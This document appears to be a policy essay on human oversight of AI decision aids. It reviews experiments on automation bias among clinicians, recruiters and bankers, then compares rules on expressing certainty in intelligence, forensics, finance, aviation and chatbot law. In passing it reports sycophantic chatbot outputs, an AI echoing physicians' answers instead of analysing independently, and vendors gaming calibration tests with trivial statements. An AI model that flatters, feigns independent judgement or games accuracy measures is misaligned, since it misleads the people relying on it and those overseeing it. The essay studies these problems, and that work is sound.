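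Explanations and practice don't necessarily help reviewers catch more errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked and had used it for several rounds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

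These findings matter most for the FDA's fourth criterion, which relies on clinicians being able to check the software's reasoning. The FDA recommends giving clinicians more information than highlighted images, which might work better. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study could clearly see that the advice had a bad basis and still followed it. Explanations may be worth requiring for other reasons, such as telling a borrower why the bank refused a loan.

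### A warning, an explanation and full authority

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre combined several remedies in one experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The team recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

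One group of professionals decided alone. A second got advice from a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a professional could see two minus signs next to "Female". A third group got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Both groups that got advice were free to reject it.

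The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The authority to override the AI therefore allowed reviewers to reintroduce discrimination as well as correct it.

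Some of the professionals may have understood the warning and followed the advice for the money, which would not be automation bias in the usual sense. They earned more if they chose people who performed well, and the generic AI was the better predictor of performance when the researchers developed the models. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and a warning can't do much to change that. But the payments were only a few euros, and real employers face discrimination law, so the experiment may not predict how often this would happen at work.

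The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring, and data that show decision makers their own performance and possible biases. Such data would at least address the problem in the knee study, where clinicians could not find out that the AI had misled them.

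### Time, and deciding before the AI does

More time might help reviewers catch errors, but it is hard to find an experiment that changes only the time available. Gitau argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

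Reviewers who are given extra time may not spend it on checking. In the knee study, the average reading took 14.0 seconds without the AI and 9.4 with it. The clinicians with no sports medicine training, whom the AI misled most often, sped up the most, from 16.1 seconds to 8.9. If a hospital schedules longer shifts for reviewing scans, its staff might finish early instead of checking more carefully.

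Designers can encourage people to think by making them wait for the AI's answer or commit to their own first. In a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so vendors might remove them in response to customer feedback.

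Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested 70 American physicians working with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for their answers without AI. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

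This is only weak evidence against committing first as a way to catch errors. The AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it was usually sound, and the researchers didn't plant any mistakes for physicians to find. When physicians revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. We would need to repeat the trial with some wrong AI analyses to learn which order makes such drops less common.

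Committing first also affected the AI. The physicians pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In 58 cases the researchers later examined, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for a second opinion. If a hospital wants physicians to commit first, it should keep their answers from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

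### Withholding doubtful advice

Another way to protect a clinician's judgement, Wang and colleagues suggest, is to hide the AI's diagnosis when it is more likely to mislead than to help. In their data, this meant hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans. They estimate that clinicians would then have abandoned 77 right answers instead of 132, and would have lost only 27 of the 833 corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen by about 9%, from 290 to 265.

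These estimates are optimistic because the researchers chose which AI diagnoses to hide using the same readings from which they calculated the benefit. They also didn't ask clinicians to read the scans again, but assumed that a clinician who saw no diagnosis would answer as she had in the round without AI. In practice, she might infer from the missing diagnosis that the scan was difficult for the AI, much as she would from a hedge.

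Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, explore a similar approach, withholding poor predictions from clinicians. They are particularly concerned about predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients, because clinicians may accept these without noticing the pattern. Clinicians then don't have to spot poor predictions themselves, but the system must be able to identify them. A rule based only on the model's own confidence will let through any mistakes the model makes confidently.

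### Choosing experienced reviewers

Article 26's requirement for competent reviewers has better evidence behind it than the duty of awareness. In the knee study, sports medicine experts abandoned a right answer because of the AI 1.6 times each on average, compared with 3.1 times for trainees and 4.5 for clinicians from outside the specialty.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern among 27 radiologists who read mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the radiologists received suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

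| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures may not apply in a clinic, because the system was simulated and was wrong much more often than most hospitals would accept.

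Experienced reviewers may also become harder to find. Gitau points out that hospitals want AI for bone marrow analysis partly because specialists are scarce. If the AI takes over the routine samples, pathologists will get less practice at the skill they need to check it, so a hospital that can meet a competence rule today could find it difficult to meet in ten years.

### What the work is like

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but a reviewer may do the job for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching statistics, the tutors had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and write feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

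The workload was manageable, but the tutors called the task boring, tedious and "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the study it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it. One tutor complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Adding review time would not have addressed this complaint.

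In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. The tutors particularly liked the filter and the sharing, but they still doubted that their work mattered, having seen it change the assistant only once.

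Some of the tutors' feedback was also inconsistent. One tutor noticed that they had criticised an answer in one chat and seen the opposite problem in another. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, and Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can replace that decision. A reviewer can't reliably catch errors if her employer hasn't decided what counts as one. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study had much the same difficulty when they asked for guidance on overriding.

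In earlier workshops by the same research group, Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses, but to do that they needed to know where it was likely to fail.

Neither project measured how many errors people caught, so neither shows that a more satisfying job leads to better oversight. They do suggest why performance in a short experiment might not last. Someone who has spent months writing comments that nobody uses has less reason to read the next conversation carefully.

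### Green's objection

In a 2021 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green concludes from the evidence of reviewers' failures that people generally can't do what oversight policies require, and that the policies can therefore make things worse. When people object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can point to its human review. The public gets a false sense of security, the agency keeps the flawed system, and the reviewer takes the blame for its mistakes. The EDPS accepts part of this argument, warning that adding a person should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

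The experiments only partly support Green's claim about human ability. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study failed to prevent discrimination. But in the knee study, the AI alone was wrong about 9% of the time, while clinicians who reviewed its diagnoses were wrong less than 4% of the time. They caught most of the AI's errors, although it misled them on some scans.

His claim about legitimacy is harder to test in a laboratory, but the US Chamber of Commerce's proposal for medical devices and the OCC's framework for banks give it some support. Under both, a system could receive lighter treatment because a human reviews it, even if the reviewer misses most errors.

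The usual reply is that oversight works in some settings and that we can find out which. The Parliament Magazine article cites drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. In a policy brief written before the EU adopted the AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed testing each high-risk use to see whether human oversight prevents harm, and giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions so that they could improve, but the final Act requires neither.

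Green and Walter both want evidence that a proposed form of oversight works. Green would require agencies to produce that evidence, and obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The two differ mainly about what should happen when oversight fails the test. Someone who sees oversight as a design problem would try to improve the interface or train reviewers better, while Green would have the agency ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. His position seems right where the algorithm is unacceptable without a working check, as with the generic hiring AI. It is less persuasive for the knee system, because clinicians were much more accurate with it than without it, despite the errors it caused.

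The remedies most often mentioned in the rules do badly by the standard of evidence that Green and Walter both want. A warning about automation bias is easy to add and probably harmless, but nobody should count on it to catch errors. The same goes for a training course until someone compares trained reviewers with untrained ones. Explanations have failed a direct test. Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system, but having it doesn't help them recognize when they should. Of the remedies in the rules, using experienced reviewers has the best support. Making people commit to an answer first and withholding doubtful advice are also promising enough to deserve larger trials with planted errors, yet Article 14, the FDA's guidance on clinical software and the American bank guidance don't ask for either measure.

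## Where does the law already govern how certainty or tone is expressed?

If warnings and training do little to help reviewers catch errors, a rule could address the output itself. Authorities have long set such rules for human experts and cockpit instruments. American intelligence analysts choose from a fixed list of words for probability, federal forensic examiners may not make certain claims of certainty in court, brokers may not exaggerate, and aircraft makers reserve red for emergencies. Rules on how AI systems communicate are newer, and most are not about certainty.

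### Intelligence analysts and the word "likely"

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a badly flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that used terms of confidence without explaining them. According to the National Intelligence University, that failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress in 2004 to require agencies to evaluate how well their products express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned this requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The director approved the standards again in January 2015 and June 2023, according to the government's page *IC Analytic Standards*.

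Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, an analyst who states how likely something is must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
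| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

If the pneumonia system followed this scale, it would call pneumonia "likely", and a physician who knew the scale would no longer have to guess whether that meant 60% or 90%. The scale is too coarse for some decisions, though. A 6% and a 19% chance of default are both "very unlikely", but the expected loss is about three times as large in the second case. The loan to the machine-parts company stops being worthwhile when the chance of default reaches about 5.6%, and neither set of terms has a boundary there.

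The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgement is. Anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an analyst's estimate of a 50% chance of default deserves much less confidence if it is based on one month of accounts. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Most AI confidence scores give a single number, so the physician can't tell a 70% based on thousands of similar patients from a 70% based on a handful.

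ODNI also says analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and should explain what causes their uncertainty. They should assess plausible alternatives, particularly where an improbable event would have a large impact. Under a similar rule, the physician's screen would show the possible blood clot.

Each agency reviews its own products against the standards and reports on this every year. ODNI also runs reviews across the agencies and prepares findings for Congress. Analysts must have annual training, and an ombuds hears their complaints about bias or politicisation. The directive doesn't mention AI, but it applies to every analytic product, so an agency could hardly argue that a paper is exempt from the standards because a language model drafted it.

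It is less clear how well this works. ODNI scores products on a rating scale, but *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scores are reliable and valid. Even a good score would show that the analyst had used the right word, but not that the reader had understood it. David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar scale from the UN climate panel's reports and found that readers' interpretations came closer to the intended ranges when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. Directive 203 doesn't require analysts to include the numbers.

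### A phrase that forensic examiners may not use

Expert witnesses in American courts have often said they hold an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". Scientists have no agreed meaning for the phrase, although it sounds like a measurement. On 6 September 2016, the Attorney General's office directed the Justice Department's laboratories to make sure their examiners stopped using it. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Uncertainty Ahead*, the department also asked its prosecutors to avoid the phrase unless a judge or the law required it.

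After banning the phrase, the department also began to prescribe what examiners may conclude. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Reasonable Degree of Scientific Certainty Documents* reproduce the department's rules for firearms examiners that took effect on 16 August 2023. An examiner who compares the marks on two bullets may report that they came from the same gun, that they did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. She may not claim that her method is infallible or has a zero error rate, that she has ruled out every other gun in the world, or, without appropriate data, that her conclusion has a particular numerical probability.

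The Justice Department monitors its examiners' testimony, a practice it announced with the first uniform language (Lab Manager, *Justice Department Announces Plans to Advance Forensic Science*). But the limits bind only the department's examiners, and state and local laboratories handle most criminal cases.

In *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making*, the criminologist Simon Cole (2018) criticized the uniform language and accused the department of ignoring scientific best practice and reversing earlier progress. An examiner who can't add "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty" can still testify that the bullet came from the gun, and the claim may sound even firmer without the qualifier.

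Research on laypeople suggests that banning strong phrases achieves little by itself. In two studies published in 2013, Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell found that people's estimates of a suspect's guilt hardly changed whether an examiner reported a fingerprint match in modest or nearly certain terms. People gave the match less weight when the examiner admitted that she could be wrong. For AI outputs, this would favour a duty to disclose doubt over a ban on certain phrases, though such an admission might affect a physician who sees it hundreds of times less than a juror who hears it once.

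### Brokers and the supervisor who checks their tone

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokers, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *2210. Communications with the Public* bars firms from making any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim". Firms may not omit a qualification if doing so would mislead, and they may put information in a footnote only if investors will still understand the message. By these standards, a firm would struggle to defend a screen that makes an unqualified claim and puts "AI can make mistakes" in the corner.

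FINRA relies heavily on advance review. A communication is "retail" if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal, a qualified supervisor at the firm, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. In their first year, firms must file their public advertising with FINRA at least 10 business days before using it. FINRA can impose a similar duty on a firm that has departed from its standards, and can ask any firm for material in a spot check. The principal reviews how strongly the claims are worded as well as whether the facts are right, which few AI oversight rules require of a reviewer.

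FINRA has told firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system writes them. But advance approval is a poor fit for chatbots, because a reply written for one customer would normally count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but a principal need not approve beforehand. A chatbot that tends to exaggerate could send 10,000 such replies in a day, reaching more people than a brochure would, before a principal had read any of them.

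The rule also bans predictions of investment performance, but the SEC relaxed this ban in October 2026. Firms could already give price targets in research reports, illustrate mathematical principles and offer certain analysis tools. They will now also be able to present projected performance or targeted returns if they meet three conditions, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). Firms need policies to ensure that the projection suits the finances and objectives of its intended audience. They must also explain the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where the figures came from. FINRA expects firms to send projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them.

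FINRA originally proposed an express requirement that the assumptions have a reasonable basis. It dropped this after public comments, telling the SEC that its general content standards provide "equivalent protection" (FINRA, 2026). State securities regulators wanted stronger safeguards. They asked for policies designed to ensure that retail investors who receive projections can understand the projections' limits, and for firms to send projections to these investors only when recommending a transaction or strategy (letter quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*).

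The change resembles the FDA's shift on risk scores. In both cases, a regulator stopped treating a number as suspect in itself and began to consider who would receive it and what else they would know. FINRA first raised the idea in February 2017, but SEC staff did not approve a narrower version until July 2024, and the commission put that approval on hold days later.

In 2024 the SEC fined five investment advisers under its own similar rule for advertising hypothetical performance without the required policies on who should see it. Such fines are evidence of what firms do, but they don't show whether investors make better decisions when they read more restrained material.

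### Red, amber and everything else

Aviation has the most detailed rule of the four, and it applies to machines. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the makers of airliners and other large aircraft must sort alerts into three ranks:

| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately, respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
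| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond afterwards | Anything but red or green |

Flight deck warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Aircraft makers must also limit the use of red, amber and yellow for other purposes on the flight deck, so that the colours keep their meaning. The same reasoning applies to hedges, which also lose their meaning when overused.

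These ranks express urgency, not certainty. A red fire warning means the pilots must act now, but it doesn't indicate how likely a fire is. The FAA addresses uncertainty at the design stage, by requiring manufacturers to minimise false and nuisance alerts. This approach makes sense when a crew has seconds to respond and can't weigh a percentage. It would suit a sepsis alarm better than a written diagnosis or a credit memo.

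The rule also requires that the crew be able to silence a faulty alert that distracts them, but the control can't be so easy to reach that they might use it by reflex. When they silence an alert, the display must show this unmistakably. A hospital has the same problem if its staff click away every caution without reading it.

The FAA checks alerts when it approves an aircraft's design. *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), which is still active, gives the FAA's advice on how makers can show compliance. Makers typically do this by describing each light or its electronic equivalent, though evaluations may take place in a laboratory, in a simulator or in flight (Department of Transportation, 2013).

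Standard formats help a crew notice an alert and understand what it calls for, but a false alert can still mislead them, as the fire message did in the simulated flight.

The current text took effect in January 2011. It replaced a rule that the FAA had not amended since 1977 and that prescribed separate coloured lights, which newer displays had made outdated. A rule prescribing phrases for language models would probably need revision much sooner.

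### What the US government asks of the models it buys

An executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 contains the most direct American requirement on how AI expresses uncertainty. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) is mainly about political bias. It allows agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

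Read literally, the order's clause on uncertainty applies only when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, reliable information about the date was neither, but the model didn't have it. The wrong dates would breach the order's general duty to be truthful, but the clause would not have required the model to admit that it was guessing. A broader reading, in which "incomplete" includes what the model lacks, would be more useful to people who rely on the model.

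Agencies enforce the order through their contracts with vendors. If a vendor doesn't comply and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. The order doesn't give anyone outside the government a right to sue.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December, explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts for language models must include both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or system, resources for users and a channel for feedback.

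An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the system-level instructions for how a model should respond when information is incomplete or contradictory, which could be useful because such instructions can suppress hedges. It can also request scores for accuracy and honesty on ambiguous questions, but the memo sets no pass mark and doesn't mention calibration. The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply its principles to them where practicable. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

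The Department of Energy dropped part of the requirement when it turned it into a contract clause. Its letter to purchasing staff, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), repeats the duty to acknowledge uncertainty in its definitions. But the clause that contractors sign defines truth-seeking as producing factual, grounded and accurate outputs "with documented limitations". A vendor could meet that definition by describing the limitations in a manual, even if every output sounded equally certain.

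The same clause partly makes up for this by barring the contractor from designing or configuring a system in a way that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability". If a system calculates a 70% chance of pneumonia and prints "The patient has pneumonia", a contracting officer could reasonably argue that its design obscures those limits. The wording of Article 14 and the FDA's guidance on clinical software is less suited to that argument. The department can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or end the contract.

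The clause doesn't require contractors to check whether stated confidence matches results, though they must test for political bias and, on request, supply evaluations of accuracy. They must also give notice of major changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, but a contractor might not count a style update that trims caveats as a major change. For now, the department has also excluded its management and operating contracts from the clause, and these cover most of its national laboratories.

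The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, has proposed a clause of its own. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their AI complied with the principles. The June draft dropped "commercial efforts", so a contractor would have to ensure compliance even if another company made the model and had no contract with the government.

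The purchasing rules are too new for anyone to know whether they have changed how models write. Agencies could find out by measuring how closely the stated certainty of outputs matched their accuracy before and after a contract took effect.

### Chatbots that comfort, flatter or pose as doctors

Laws on consumer chatbots regulate style more explicitly, but they focus on emotional attachment and chatbots passing as human. California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), is one of the first of its kind and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the first with protections tailored to minors. It requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to remind users they know to be minors,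 at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

This law does not limit how certain a companion chatbot may sound. It also excludes bots that companies use only for business operations, or for "productivity and analysis related to source information", so it does not cover a tool that drafts credit memos.

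California's other law comes closer to governing expressed confidence because it deals with false claims of professional authority. State law already banned people from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licence to practise a health profession. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends this ban to AI. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), it covers a system's "advertising or functionality", which includes what a chatbot writes to its users. Developers and deployers face the same oversight and enforcement as anyone else who misuses such terms, much of it by the boards that license health professionals.

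The law concerns terms, letters and phrases, so a chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Lee" would clearly violate it. A chatbot that never used a title but wrote in the calm, assured manner of an experienced physician probably would not. A vendor in California could therefore follow the Spanish guide's advice and explain insulin doses in a doctor's manner, but it would have to choose its words carefully.

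In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published broader draft measures for comment. They cover services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from designing these services to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or foster addiction. It would also bar them from using emotional traps or misleading information to lead users into unreasonable decisions, which overlaps with the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and large services would need a security assessment. The draft would make providers responsible for how their systems relate to users, but it sets no standard for matching certainty to evidence.

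In December 2025, more than 40 American state attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They warned that some of these might already break state law, and asked for testing before release, independent audits and a way to notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs. The request for testing addressed a gap that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had exposed that April. The letter creates no new duties, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to plead ignorance if a state later sued.

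### Reviewers and consumers

The table compares these measures, leaving aside the constitutional objections that some of them may face.

| Measure | What it regulates | Method | Person protected | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | Words for likelihood and confidence | Fixed vocabulary | Officials who use intelligence | Internal reviews, with findings to Congress |
| Forensic testimony limits | Claims of certainty in court | Banned claims and prescribed conclusions | Jurors, judges and defendants | Monitoring by the Justice Department |
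| FINRA Rule 2210 | Exaggeration and forecasts | Banned claims, with approval in advance | Investors | Principals, filings, spot checks and discipline |
| 14 CFR 25.1322 | Urgency of cockpit alerts | Design duty with fixed colours | Flight crew, and through them passengers | FAA design approval |
| US order and budget-office memo | Truthfulness, uncertainty and political neutrality | Contract term | Government users and the public they serve | Correction or termination |
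| California SB 243 | Pretence of humanity, self-harm content, long use by minors | Disclosure and design duties | Consumers, especially minors | Private lawsuits |
| California AB 489 | Implied health-care licence | Banned claims | Patients and consumers | Licensing boards and existing penalties |
| China's draft measures | Emotional manipulation and dependence | Design duty | Consumers | Internet regulator |
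| Attorneys general's letter | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | Request for tests and audits | Consumers, especially children | Possible suits under existing law |

Three of the nine mainly help people who make decisions as part of their job: the intelligence directive, the alerting rule and the federal purchasing policy. The directive is the closest model for AI outputs. Its readers have to decide how far to rely on a judgement from someone who knows the evidence better, much like a physician reading an AI's diagnosis or a loan officer reading an AI's memo. Jurors are in a similar position, but they are laypeople, and a defence lawyer can press the examiner on her doubts.

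The consumer measures mostly do not cover workplaces. California's companion law excludes business tools, and FINRA's Rule 2210 excludes a firm's internal communications, so a brokerage's AI could give the firm's own analysts exaggerated claims without breaking the rule. Legislators may assume that professionals can protect themselves, but the experiments on physicians give little support to that assumption, at least when the advice is wrong and looks well founded.

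Reviewers' protection also depends on who employs them. If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a language model for its hospitals, the contract must include the truth-seeking principle, and a physician there can report an output that fails to disclose uncertainty. None of the nine measures would require the same model to disclose uncertainty to a physician at a private hospital.

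## Should the style of AI outputs be regulated, and in what form?

Lawmakers could also protect reviewers outside government with a general rule on how much confidence AI outputs may express. They should first ask why hospitals, banks and employers don't already demand that vendors' AI systems express confidence accurately.

### Why the market may not fix it

A loan officer who reads "a strong credit" can check the borrower's accounts, but she can't check how reliably the system uses that phrase. The vendor can check this by testing the system on past cases. The vendor also chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides whether to show a percentage on the screen.

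The case for regulating how AI outputs express confidence is stronger in hiring than in business lending. A bank bears its own loan losses, so it has good reason to refuse to buy a memo-writing tool unless the vendor shows that its confident memos are right more often than its tentative ones. An employer has much less reason to insist on this. If it receives 200 applications for one job and overconfident software leads the recruiter to reject the best candidate, the second best will probably do nearly as well. The rejected applicant loses a job, and she had no say in which software the employer bought.

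Vendors may also lose sales if their software admits uncertainty. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were less willing to use an AI that wrote "I'm not sure", although that phrase helped them most. This evidence is only suggestive, because willingness reported on a questionnaire may not predict purchases, and a vendor with well-calibrated software could advertise its calibration. But advertising would work only if buyers had a trustworthy way to compare vendors, which they mostly lack at present.

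### The proposal on careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a new legal duty for language model providers, aimed at reducing "careless speech". They use the term for responses to factual questions when users would reasonably take the responses as authoritative but the responses lack appropriate care for the truth. A response can be careless because it contains errors, omits vital context, relies on a single school of thought or misuses its sources. It can also be careless because it gives no sign of uncertainty, for example where the training data include few relevant sources or the model's answers vary substantially. Outsiders can check whether answers vary by repeating the question, as Kalai and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3.

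The duty would cover general-purpose models, specialised ones and the commercial products built on them. Providers would have to draw on diverse sources, report on how they align their models with the truth, and involve the public in that work. According to the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), practical steps would include being open about a model's limitations and building confidence scores into its outputs.

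Wachter and her co-authors find few duties of this kind in EU law, and most of those bind particular professions or public institutions. Their most promising precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete function, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed a businessman's name. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this infringed his rights because users expected the words to have some real connection with him, even though the suggestions reflected other people's searches. By the same reasoning, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" might not excuse an output that readers naturally take as fact. But the court required Google to act only after someone reported a suggestion, and the businessman won because his reputation was at stake. A wrong diagnosis usually harms nobody's reputation, and the physician may act on it before anyone can report it.

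The proposal as a whole is a poor fit for human oversight. It mainly addresses the gradual damage that subtle errors do to science, education and public knowledge, and Wachter and colleagues say that the harms they envision do not occur in the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. A diversity of sources matters for a question about history, but a loan officer doesn't need a range of views on whether the borrower's largest customer has renewed its contract. Wachter and colleagues also accept that people can justifiably disagree about whether an output is careless, which would make fines hard to defend.

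The part about uncertainty is more useful here, and it can be used without the rest. It requires less than a duty to tell the truth, because a system can meet it and still be wrong, as long as it warned that it might be. The harm is also easier to identify when a particular applicant misses out on a job than when public knowledge slowly gets worse.

### Would a rule do more harm than good?

The right wording depends on the reader. A radiologist may want "70%", while a patient may need "probably pneumonia, but we should rule out a clot". No official list of phrases would suit both, which is a good argument against prescribing words. A regulator can instead require that the intended readers come away with roughly the right degree of certainty, and let the vendor work out how to achieve this.

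Another worry is that vendors would comply by hedging everything, which did worse than hedging nothing in the earlier calculation based on Kim's results. A rule therefore also has to count too little certainty as a failure, as the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI would.

Vendors could also game the measurements by adding trivial statements that are easy to get right. Suppose a hiring system makes 100 statements about applicants, all in wording that recruiters read as 95% certain. Twenty of them affect the decision, and only 12 of those are right. The other 80 repeat details such as current job titles, and all are right. Across all 100 statements, the system is right 92% of the time, so it appears overconfident by only 3 percentage points. On the 20 that affect the decision, it is right 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 35 points.

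A regulator can make gaming harder, though not impossible, by scoring only the statements that bear on the decision and by drawing test cases from the system's logs. But the accuracy figures that the AI Act already requires can be gamed in the same way, and few people would conclude that vendors should stop publishing them.

Some will object that professionals should judge for themselves, as Makary argued about clinicians. People do learn which colleagues exaggerate, and they could learn the same about software if they got quick feedback. But a recruiter rarely finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done. A rule on expressed confidence also leaves her free to disagree with the software. The objection is much stronger against hiding doubtful advice from her, because then someone else decides what she can consider.

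The objection that lawmakers would do more good by making systems more accurate is harder to answer. In the same calculation, physicians who saw no hedges missed 67 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and selective hedging reduced this to 55. Raising accuracy from 90% to 92% would reduce it to about 54 without any hedges. If a vendor can afford only one of these improvements, it should probably choose accuracy.

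A vendor can usually improve both its system's accuracy and the way it displays outputs, at least to some extent. It may not know how to make the system more accurate, but it can nearly always change what the screen shows. Greater accuracy may also make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Liability is attractive because it lets the vendor find the cheapest way to prevent harm. Its drawback is that someone must first be harmed and then prove that the wording caused the harm.

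### Is a model's output protected speech?

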